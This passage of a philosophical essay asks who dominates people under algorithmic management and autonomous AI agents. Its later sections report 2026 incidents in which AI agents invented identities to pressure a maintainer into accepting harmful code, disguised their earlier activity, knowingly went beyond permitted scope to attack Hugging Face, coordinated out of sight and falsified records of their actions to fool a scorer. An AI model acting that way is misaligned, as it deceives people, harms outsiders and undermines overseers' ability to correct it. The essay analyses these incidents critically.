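If structures are only sources of domination, an AI system without a will can only be a source too. The risk score would then contribute to the office's power over the woman much as a marriage law contributes to a husband's power over his wife.

Hasan objects that the facilitation view makes domination independent of its social conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection, the view implies that a slaveholder and a back-alley bandit differ only in their means, since the slaveholder relies on law and custom and the bandit on a gun. Hasan thinks this leaves out what makes slavery distinctive. But Pettit already accepts that muggers dominate, and he can add that slavery is far worse because it lasts for life, covers almost every choice and is backed by the police. The objection will therefore persuade only those who already think that slavery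 and mugging differ in kind.

Gädeke has a stronger argument. Even the best laws can only make muggings rare and punish the muggers. If a mugger's passing power counts as domination, the most republicans can promise is that interference will be unlikely, as Carter and Kramer have long argued. By contrast, a society can abolish the norms and laws that give some people standing power over others. Republicans who want their ideal to differ from secure non-interference therefore have a reason to accept that dominating power always has a social basis, but they don't have to accept that this basis can dominate by itself.

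The disagreement affects what we should say if the minister, the managers and the engineers all resign and leave the AI agent running. By Lovett's reasoning, claimants would then have no master unless the agent has a will or someone else takes over. On Gädeke's theory, claimants would remain systemically dominated if banks, landlords and courts still treated the agent's decisions as binding and claimants still had no standing to object.

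Agents may also have structural power that does not work through what they do. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that some agents have such power, against the intuition that an agent's power operates only through intentional actions. A platform company might be an example if politicians avoided regulating it for fear of annoying its users, even though the company had never asked the politicians to hold back. Critics would answer that the company was merely lucky, since someone can do well without exerting any power.

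### Too much domination and nobody to complain to

Structural theories also face the worry that they count too much as domination. Structures constantly limit everybody's choices. English grammar constrains anyone who wants to be understood, and a website that accepts dates in only one format constrains anyone who fills in its form. If every such limit counted, calling something domination would no longer be a serious criticism.

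Gädeke answers that a structure dominates only if it systematically empowers some people and disempowers others. Language usually doesn't, because all its speakers help determine what words mean and can change those meanings. The website's date format is harmless if it inconveniences everyone equally. A fraud system that routinely treats one group's claims as false is different, particularly if that group has no say in what counts as suspicious. Rutger Claassen and Lisa Herzog propose a stricter limit for economic life. They think structural domination also requires a dominator, an agent that can impose its will enough to compromise another person's ability to act.

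Calling AI a "component" also risks understating its role. The office's electricity supply is also a component of the arrangement that stops the woman's payments. The fraud system matters more because it sorts people into those the office believes and those it doesn't. The AI agent matters more still because it settles what "living with a partner" means when the law leaves this open. A structural theory can recognise these differences, but only by examining what each system does. It also can't rule out that one of the components is an agent with power of its own.

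With no dominator, the woman also seems to have nobody to complain to. Gädeke (2021), in *Who Should Fight Domination?*, distinguishes moral responsibility for how people act within a dominating structure from political responsibility for the domination itself. Gädeke argues that people in positions of power or disempowerment should acknowledge those positions and undermine them instead of simply using them. Bystanders who do not help reproduce the domination have only a limited responsibility to support the struggle against it. The woman could therefore make demands of the clerk who accepts every fraud warning without question, even though the clerk is not her master.

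This answer depends on enough people in the structure being able to act differently. According to the encyclopedia, ordinary white southerners maintained racial segregation in the American South without any mass coordination, through their everyday conduct as parents, teachers and salesmen. Such people can also weaken a structure by refusing to take part. If software does the clerk's checking, the bank's blocking and the letting agency's screening, fewer people can refuse.

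## Who dominates workers under algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, rate or dismiss workers. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites a 2025 OECD survey in which 90% of the American managers polled had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Software may manage drivers and couriers who find work through apps almost entirely. Shaf Hussain, a London food courier quoted in Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), accepts that the companies control him but enjoys some independence: "I've not got any human boss on me." A republican would want to know whether he has no master, has the company as his master, or has a master that isn't human.

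### A closed account

In a hypothetical case, a man has driven for a ride-hailing company for four years as an independent contractor.

1. One Friday night, he cancels four trips because a closed road keeps him from reaching the passengers. Fraud-detection software compares his record with those of drivers who accepted trips only to collect cancellation fees, and gives his account a score of 91.
2. The company has set the limit at 90, so the software blocks the account. An automatic message tells him that he has broken the terms of use, but not how.
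3. He appeals and explains about the road. He gets the standard reply to fraud appeals, which thanks him for his message and tells him that the decision is final.
4. A week later, the software closes the account. No employee has read his explanation, and he still owes weekly payments on his car.

The details above are invented, but such things happen. Muldoon and Raekstad's *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022) reports that algorithms have deleted workers' accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision, and that workers who ask questions often get a template reply first.

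Six candidates might dominate the driver. For each, we can ask whether it has power over his account, has a will, and could have stopped the closure.

| Candidate | Power over the account? | A will? | Able to stop the closure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes | Yes, if companies are agents | Yes |
| Its managers | Some of them | Yes | Some of them |
| The designers | Only through the company | Yes | Not without the company's consent |
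| Passengers | A little, through ratings | Yes, but no shared one | No |
| The fraud software | It carries out the closure | No sign of one | No |
| The labour market | No | No | No |

The company's power over the driver is the easiest to establish. Its terms of use let it close his account, and it could reopen the account without asking anyone. If the company turned against him while everyone else's wishes stayed the same, he would lose his work, so the company passes Kolodny's test for having a power of its own.

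Managers have only as much of this power as their jobs give them. The head of the fraud team can raise the limit to 95 or restore a single account. A support worker who read the appeal and believed it might be unable to do either.

The designers chose to treat cancellations as a sign of fraud, so they may have contributed more than anyone to this result. But a designer who felt sorry for the driver could help him only if the company accepted a change to the code. A designer who disliked him could secretly add a line of code that blocked his account, as a hacker could. Gädeke would call that capacity opportunistic, since the company would presumably remove the line once it found out.

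Passengers played no part in this closure, but bad ratings can also get a driver's account closed. Muldoon and Raekstad quote a worker who felt "at the mercy of random people", and they think rating systems put workers under customers' uncontrolled power. One passenger's power depends on the driver's record. Suppose the company reviews anyone whose average falls below 4.7 out of 5. A single one-star rating brings a beginner with nine perfect ratings down to 4.6, but it leaves a driver with 499 perfect ratings at 4.99. Any one passenger can therefore trigger a review of the beginner, but it would take a large number to trigger one of the experienced driver, and those passengers don't know one another or share a plan.

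The fraud software closes the driver's account, but it has no discretion because the formula and the limit determine the outcome. New data could change his score, but that would not mean the software had come to want something different from him.

The labour market determines how much losing an account would hurt a worker, though it can't close the account itself. If five other apps would take him on the next day, the company would have little power over him. Muldoon and Raekstad note that Pettit and the political theorist Robert Taylor think workers can have considerable control over their work when markets are competitive or everyone has a basic income. Muldoon and Raekstad side with the labour republicans, who think that workers under capitalism have to accept some boss or other.

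### Domination through software

On Muldoon and Raekstad's theory, the driver's bosses dominate him. Muldoon and Raekstad define domination much as Pettit does, and call it *algorithmic* when an algorithm directly determines at least part of how the dominating power operates. "Directly" means the algorithm's instructions can reach the worker without a person first interpreting them or deciding on them.

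This definition describes how a power works but does not specify who holds it. Muldoon and Raekstad even count Blunt's machines, which still enforce a dead legislator's apartheid laws, as a case of algorithmic domination. They take no position on whether only agents can dominate. In the workplace, however, they think the dominators are clearly the owners and managers, who form a group agent because they share the intention to run the workforce through this system.

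It may be more accurate to call the company the dominator. A pension fund with shares in the company is one of its owners, but may know nothing about how the company handles fraud. Muldoon and Raekstad come close to this view themselves when they write that the powers belong to the corporate entity and not to the algorithms in isolation.

They argue that bosses already had three powers over workers, and that software enlarges all of them:

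- *Controlling what workers know.* In one early study, the Uber app showed a driver the passenger's average rating but not the destination, so he couldn't tell whether a trip was worth taking.
- *Deciding who does which task, and how.* Pay that changes from minute to minute can make it costly to refuse a job or log off. No human supervisor could adjust the terms so often for thousands of people.
- *Assessing, rewarding and punishing workers.* The software can turn ratings and refused jobs into bonuses, reviews or dismissal.

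A worker is more dominated than before if a company can interfere with more of his choices and he still can't control how it does so. Muldoon and Raekstad add that the company may use its power more harshly, because managers who rarely deal with workers make fewer concessions to them. A supervisor who knew about the closed road might have let the driver off, but the driver would then have owed his job to the supervisor's leniency, as a slave owes his comfort to a kind master.

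Muldoon and Raekstad also discuss worker-owned companies. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has software that matches couriers with orders and calculates their routes. The couriers can decide together what the software should aim for and how fast they must deliver. Muldoon and Raekstad think these couriers could use the software without being dominated, which would be impossible if dispatch software were itself a master.

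The comparison is imperfect because a co-operative doesn't need the constantly changing pay and the penalties that make the commercial apps so powerful. Muldoon and Raekstad also admit that a co-operative's managers could come to dominate members who don't use their votes, and that competition might force co-operatives to copy their rivals. Christiaens (2024) likewise defends worker-owned platforms but acknowledges that they face serious challenges.

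Muldoon and Raekstad would still blame the bosses if the software came to need hardly any human help, because the bosses chose to introduce it and continue to sustain it. Having introduced the software makes a company responsible for it but, as with the farmer and his bull, doesn't show that the company still controls it. Continuing to sustain it is better evidence of power, since it implies that the company could stop. The driver's company could stop at any time, so it is his master. If the software had a will, though, the company might not be his only master.

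### Varoufakis's algo-bosses

In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist Yanis Varoufakis writes that algorithms have already replaced bosses in transport, delivery and warehousing. These "algo-bosses" assign work at a rate they choose, cut people's hours and dismiss them for inefficiency, and dismissed workers can't reach anyone able to explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this passage as describing a possible modern counterpart to traditional mastery, one "without agential dominators".

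Varoufakis's own view is less clear. He writes that algorithms "turned into agents", and attributes this mostly to reinforcement learning, a method in which a program measures how well its actions serve a goal set by engineers and alters itself to do better. But he also calls devices such as Amazon's Alexa "mindless appendages" of a network and says that they exercise power on behalf of a very small number of people. In The Guardian's *The big idea* (2023), he pictures Amazon as a town where everything belongs to a man called Jeff, whose "algo-sheriff" works for him, policing the traders and collecting their fees. He also thinks that warehouse workers' conditions are essentially the same as those of nineteenth-century millworkers, whose machines also set the pace for the owner's benefit.

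On this evidence, Varoufakis does see a master behind the algo-boss. The encyclopedia's reading could still be right about some workplaces, particularly if, as it describes, the algorithms generate their own standards of efficiency. Nobody at the company would then have chosen the standard, but somebody would still have chosen to dismiss workers who failed to meet whatever standard the algorithms generated.

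He also claims that learning algorithms are agents. A program that keeps adjusting drivers' pay to have enough of them on the road is closer to having a goal than a fraud score is. But if it can only raise or lower pay, it is still more like a thermostat than like Bennett's hunting animal. It would have a better claim to being an agent if it could also send messages, offer bonuses and hold back trips, and if it switched methods when one failed.

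To compare the two theories, suppose the driver's company replaced its software with two hundred clerks who applied the same formula by hand, with orders to ignore all excuses. He would still lose his account. Muldoon and Raekstad can say that the company is still his master and has only changed its methods. If the software had literally been his master, then replacing it with clerks would have given him a new one, which seems strange when the company treats him exactly as it did before.

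Varoufakis identifies a real change in what it is like to lose a job under algorithmic management. The driver has nobody to plead with and no reason to hope that anyone felt bad about dismissing him. But the company chose to answer appeals with a template, and it could have a person answer the phone instead.

### Evidence from platform work

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to drivers' pay after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in Britain in 2023. Fares used to depend on distance and time, and Uber took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based partly on factors that Uber doesn't disclose. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to see the data companies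 hold on them. The records volunteered by 258 drivers covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Average pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count time waiting for trips and don't deduct costs such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. The amount it kept for each hour of driving, before its other costs, was 38% higher than from 2020 to early 2022, partly because it took a larger share of more expensive fares.

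The researchers also tested how much experience helped drivers predict their pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in the next. A model trained on trips from 2021 explained about 84% of the variation in 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 did much worse in 2023 than guessing the average every time. Models trained and tested on trips after the change did well, so pay still followed a pattern, but it was no longer the pattern drivers had spent years learning.

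Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused all of this, since passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may also have changed. Their volunteers were a small part of a British workforce of about 100,000, and may have been more likely than other drivers to have had problems with Uber.

For republicans, the fall in pay matters less than Uber's ability to change the terms on its own. A pay rise introduced in the same way would have left drivers just as dominated. One driver told the researchers that drivers had all agreed to the new system "because we do not have any other option". Another learned from a passenger that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber chose a system that could produce that split, though probably nobody there chose it for that trip. The company also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid, and later banned them from asking.

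One driver's remarks seem to fit the idea of an algo-boss better. After turning down two jobs, he said, a driver wonders whether the system is ignoring him and accepts the next one "whether it suits me or not". Such drivers behave towards the app much as the cook behaves towards the boy king. But people can try to please something that has no attitude towards them, as sailors did by making offerings to the sea. The drivers are guessing at a rule that Uber controls, since Uber can find out whether its software penalises refusals, and can tell drivers or change the software. The study found that drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more jobs, but this doesn't show that the software was rewarding them for it.

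Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey, published in March 2026, of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux. They worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Workers who could easily leave for something better probably wouldn't stay on such terms. The organisation, which campaigns for stronger protection, also cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden in which delivery riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. These figures don't show that apps caused the accidents, but some workers Human Rights Watch interviewed in other countries said that bonuses and ratings had pushed them into accepting unsafe jobs.

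### How the law identifies the decision-maker

European data protection law gives people some protection against important decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. If someone like the driver sues over his dismissal, the court may therefore have to determine whether a person or a program made the decision.

In April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers in Britain. The court concluded that the dismissals could be regarded as fully automated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). In other cases, Uber argued that its staff had checked the software's findings, and a lower court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers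 of a barrister who had assisted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) adds that the court could point to no case in which Uber's risk team had talked to a driver after a warning and a temporary block before deciding whether to close the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* states that a review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The finding that no person had really decided made Uber more answerable, because companies have extra duties to explain fully automated decisions. The court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information from the drivers as a trade secret (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). So the law can treat a dismissal as the company's act even when it accepts that software made the decision.

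The European Union's Platform Work Directive starts from the working relationship instead. It presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls him, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include automated monitoring and decision-making, and that a contract calling the worker self-employed will count for little if the app is effectively managing him. Greater control through the app therefore strengthens the case that the company is his employer, which fits Muldoon and Raekstad's theory well.

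According to Human Rights Watch, the directive also bans firing by algorithm and requires companies to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* lists the rights to have a person review significant decisions and to contest them.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most were late. By late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. Some workers already had similar protection because Spain (in 2021) and Belgium (in 2023) had passed their own laws presuming employment, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Poland's draft goes further than the directive requires. It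 would let labour inspectors reclassify workers without waiting for a worker to ask, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) sets out its two main rules, which take effect on 1 July 2027:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.
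- If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate.

The act doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, told the press that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". He treats the instrument view as a goal for the law to secure, whereas Muldoon and Raekstad present it as already true.

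The act would not help the driver in the hypothetical case, because it doesn't cover independent contractors. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered them, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). That bill would also have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main data for automated decisions about workers. Newsom objected that this restriction could prevent companies from rewarding people who did well, according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). Under the new act, the people who review an automated dismissal may use online customer reviews to corroborate it, so passengers' comments could help confirm the dismissal.

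### Whether a human reviewer changes who dominates

Human review can prevent mistakes. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds from the employee's file that she was on legally protected leave, the employer can't use the flag against her. Whether review also changes who dominates a worker depends on what the reviewer can do and who controls the reviewer.

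If the driver's company gave an employee thirty seconds to look at each fraud score and press "confirm", its power over drivers would not change. The Dutch appeal court took roughly this view of Uber's checks.

A more serious reviewer would read the driver's explanation, look up the closed road and reopen the account. The driver would probably be very relieved, but Sparks and Jayaram would point out that his livelihood now depends on someone's discretion. He has a reason to please the reviewer and to hope that the reviewer is in a good mood. A reviewer who can only cancel account closures is less dangerous than an official who can also start them, since he can't pursue a driver whom the software has left alone, but he still decides which drivers' explanations to believe.

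The company remains the master in both versions. It hires the reviewer, decides how long he may spend on each case, and can replace him if he reopens too many accounts. The driver gains no power, though the reviewer may gain some, as an overseer does.

The Californian rules leave employers considerable discretion. A reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the software's result. If a similar rule applied to the driver, the reviewer could confirm that he had cancelled four trips and approve the closure without learning about the road. The act also restricts only what an employer may do with an automated result, so an employer may still be able to dismiss a worker for other reasons without using the software.

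To be less dominated, the driver would need a check that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, such as the right to keep working until an independent tribunal had heard him. Courts can provide such a check, but it may come late. Six months after the drivers won their appeal in Amsterdam, a court there found that Uber had still not complied with its order. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), the court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

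## How the answer changes as AI systems act more on their own

A benefits office could hand its work over to machines gradually. It might begin with a fixed table of rules and end, some years later, with an AI agent that nobody there can correct. We can divide this change into five stages:

1. *A fixed rule.* A computer applies the officials' table.
2. *A trained score.* Payment stops automatically if the claimant's risk score is above the cut-off.
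3. *A supervised AI agent.* The system plans and carries out the investigation, but an official reads the file and decides whether to stop the payment.
4. *An AI agent with delegated authority.* The system stops payments itself, and officials look at a case only after a complaint.
5. *An AI agent beyond correction.* It has the same authority, but the office can no longer retrain it, overrule it or manage without it.

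The stage an office has reached depends on what its officials do. If one official has to approve three hundred suspensions in a morning, the AI agent has delegated authority, even if the office calls it supervised. A system can also be beyond correction without being an agent, as with Blunt's example of machines that enforce a dead legislator's laws.

The instrument view, the structural account, and what we can call the *functional-agency view* each imply a verdict on the woman's position at every stage. The functional-agency view combines Pettit's account of domination with List's account of machines. On this view, a system dominates people if it meets List and Pettit's conditions for agency, has discretion, and has power over them that they can't check. The table assumes that the woman has no effective way to challenge a suspension.

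| Stage | Instrument view | Functional-agency view | Structural account | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The office dominates her | The office dominates her | Laws and institutions dominate her, and the table is one of their rules | Starting point |
| Trained score | The office | The office | The same structure, which the score helps to reproduce | Nobody wrote the formula, so it is harder to dispute, but it has no goals or discretion |
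| Supervised AI agent | The office | The office, although the system is now an agent | The same structure, including officials' readiness to trust the system's warnings | The system pursues a goal, but a person still decides |
| Delegated authority | The office, which chose to delegate | The office and the system | The same structure, in which banks and landlords act on the system's decisions | The system settles open questions, and she loses her money before anyone reviews the case |
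| Beyond correction | Perhaps nobody | The system | The same structure, for as long as other institutions accept the system's decisions | The office can no longer get its way |

The structural account changes least because it never depended on identifying a master. The instrument view and the functional-agency view give the same answer until the office delegates its authority, but for different reasons. On the functional-agency view, the supervised system is like a king's adviser, who has a will of his own but is not the courtiers' master as long as the king makes up his own mind.

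Once no one can correct the system, it is hard to say who holds the power on the instrument view. The minister who bought the system may be to blame, but he no longer has power over the woman's payments. Defenders of the view could say that she now faces a hazard rather than domination, like someone who lives below a failing dam. On the functional-agency view, the system still dominates her, although the minister no longer does.

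Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence about these verdicts, because in both, AI agents did things the people running them had not asked for.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models to measure how well AI agents could solve it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

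In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

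The agents' behavior reflected AISI's will only in a limited sense. AISI set the challenge, gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, but it never told them to deceive anyone, or told them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But the behavior sometimes occurred even when agents had everything they needed to solve it properly.

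The agent's behaviour is fairly strong evidence of functional agency. It invented identities, sent messages to other people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. These were different means to the same end, as Bennett's unity condition requires. AISI warns that it can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world. If the agent believed it was in a fictional test, it would still have been pursuing a goal, but it would be harder to say that it meant to deceive a real person.

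The incident is much weaker evidence that an AI system can dominate anyone. On Pettit's account, misleading people interferes with their choices, so the agent did attempt to interfere. But the maintainer could turn it down and had no need to stay on good terms with it. Unlike a slaveholder, who has no need to disguise himself, the agent used false identities because it could not approve the code itself.

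### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

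Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way. They believed a scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool it. The program made no such check, so they had nothing to gain from the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident shows that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

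OpenAI had told the agents to complete their tasks, but its instructions allowed only one way of doing so. The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond what was allowed. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

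The agents controlled some of Hugging Face's servers for about two days. Pettit thinks a mugger dominates his victim, so he might say the agents briefly dominated the company or the people whose data they could reach. On Gädeke's theory, the agents' power was opportunistic, because no law or custom supported it and it ended when Hugging Face locked them out. The agents were looking for information about a scoring program, and nobody at Hugging Face had to seek their favour.

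An agent with an ordinary job at the benefits office could have more of the power that worries republicans than 700 much more capable agents that broke into a company. This is because the benefits agent's power would be robust in Gädeke's sense, and the claimant would have to satisfy it again next month.

### Groups of AI agents as possible dominators

None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done so much alone. If they had any power to dominate, it may have belonged to them as a group. That depends on whether they were organised enough to be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense.

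The July agents had some of this organisation. They divided the work, and one agent acted as a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they picked at random had received assignments that could be traced to it. The agents also developed rules for pausing work and vetoing proposals. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea.

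For the sake of what they called the "collective", some agents volunteered for experiments that might help the others but would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks. One agent with a large computing budget left was reluctant to end its run early, but the others persuaded it to.

But the agents' organisation often broke down. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop. One announced a risky plan and allowed about forty seconds for objections before going ahead. A few refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI concludes that the swarm was not "a perfectly coherent intelligence". Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI systems to read the enormous record, and warn that those systems may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

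About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, which complicates the evidence, because copies stuck on impossible tasks may do similar things without being organised. But their being copies can't explain the assignments and vetoes, which required agents to respond to one another.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for such cases. They count a group as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. One of their examples is a learning program with two parts, an "actor" and a "critic". The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Together they behave like a single agent that aims at the reward, although neither part does so alone.

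The test needs a further condition, because we can describe anything as pursuing a goal if we choose a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour would differ in different circumstances. They don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency.

Each of the July agents was trying to get a passing score and could use the others' discoveries, so we could have predicted much of what they did without supposing that the group had a goal. Some agents volunteered for experiments that made their own success less likely, which is better evidence of a group goal. But some of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

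The July agents seem to fall between a team and a company on Lovett and Pettit's scale. Unlike a team of boycotters, they responded to many situations nobody had planned for. But they had no settled membership, and their organisation depended on a few coordinators. Activity on the message board dropped sharply when many agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July.

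AI agents may also team up more easily than people do. The jogger in the park is fairly safe because a man who asks a stranger to help him attack her may be reported. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's objection to the idea that groups can have intentions of their own. Velasquez argues that only individuals with conscious minds really have intentions. We can treat a company as if it had them, but its actions always originate with its members. If he is right and AI agents are not conscious, then neither the agents nor a group of them has real intentions. But republicans who count companies and states as dominators have already rejected this view.

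A group of AI agents would be a more plausible dominator if it had a recognised place in society. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form group agents such as fully automated corporations, either by design or through market forces. The small-town landlord company run entirely by AI agents would be one such corporation, and it would have standing power over its tenants.

The benefits office could create something similar by accident. Suppose it uses one AI agent to search bank records, another to question landlords, and a third to suspend payments whenever the other two agree. None of them could cut the woman off on its own judgment, so an official who checked them one at a time might conclude that none had much power. But if they learned to adjust to one another's findings and pursue a common aim, the group could hold the power to cut her off.

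### Rebellious instruments or negligent owners

Both incidents cast doubt on the instrument view's claim that an AI system only transmits or enlarges its owners' power. OpenAI didn't want to attack Hugging Face, had not permitted the attack and gained nothing from it. We can say that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, but only in the sense that a firm "does" what its employees do against instructions. Fourie argues that an AI system's actions become harder to attribute to particular people when the system adopts intermediate goals that nobody gave it. Fourie also notes that nobody has identified the companies, or the developers who set up the tests, as the agents who performed the unauthorised acts.

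Others may see only negligence and bad training. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people running the security response in early July did not realise how significant these were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. AISI also accepts that its own choices partly enabled what its agents did.

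There is also evidence that the owner's choices made a great difference. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would break into infrastructure, it found that running the model with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software could make this over a hundred times less likely. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On this reading, the company carelessly failed to contain the model.

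But the owners' negligence doesn't show that the agents were mere instruments. A violent overseer still chooses whom to beat, even if the slaveholder was negligent in hiring him and ignoring the complaints. Bad training can explain how an agent came to have a goal, but it doesn't show that the agent has none. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of "alignment" as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The term wouldn't apply in this sense to a broken lock, so OpenAI's diagnosis fits awkwardly with the idea that its agents had no aims.

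In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name suits both readings, because a genie serves whoever makes the wish but may carry it out in a way the wisher doesn't like.

The negligence reading is right about the power over outsiders. Whether the agents could reach Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's decisions about training and safeguards, which Hugging Face could not control. This supports the instrument view's claim that the owners have uncontrolled power. The incidents mainly count against its other claim, that the system can't have any power of its own. They don't refute that claim, because neither incident gave an agent lasting power over people, but they make it harder to assume that an agent with delegated authority will use it only as its owners would wish.

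### Who benefits from an off switch

Owners can correct an AI system by overruling it, retraining it or switching it off. As long as they can do this, they have delegated power to the system rather than lost it. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first security alert. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. OpenAI then quarantined the main model's weights so that nobody could keep using it as before.

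An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. The July agents developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsifications, all of them small tests, in about 7% of the records they examined. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program and seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people. But an official deciding whether to correct a system may depend on the same sort of records.

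OpenAI now expects staff to pause a system if they can't establish within thirty minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. A benefits office with similar rules could limit how long its AI agent held power unchecked by any official. But the office would decide what counts as a serious alert, and one woman's missing rent might not qualify.

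Switching a system off can also harm the people under its power. If the AI agent pays forty thousand claimants and wrongly suspends a few hundred of them, turning it off may leave everyone without money. An office that has dismissed its clerks may therefore be unable to switch the agent off without causing unacceptable harm. The system could reach the last stage this way without ever resisting correction.

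Retraining the system would keep the payments going, but it takes time and may go wrong, and whoever controls the retraining has power over every claimant. So if the system dominates the woman, the ability to retrain it may reduce the system's power over her but preserve the office's.

*Digital Domination* quotes an earlier definition of domination by Pettit, in which a dominator can interfere "with impunity and at will". An AI agent that its owner can correct may not have impunity, but this does little for a claimant if the owner is satisfied with how the agent treats her. *Digital Domination* uses Pettit's term "antipower" for the power that people need over those who have power over them. A right to keep receiving her payments until an independent tribunal had heard her case would give the woman some antipower, even against a system that the office could not correct, as long as the system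 could not block the payments.

In both incidents, the people affected could defend themselves without the owners' help. The maintainer rejected the code, and Hugging Face shut the agents out before OpenAI knew they were responsible. The woman in the flat has no comparable way to shut the office's AI agent out of her payments.

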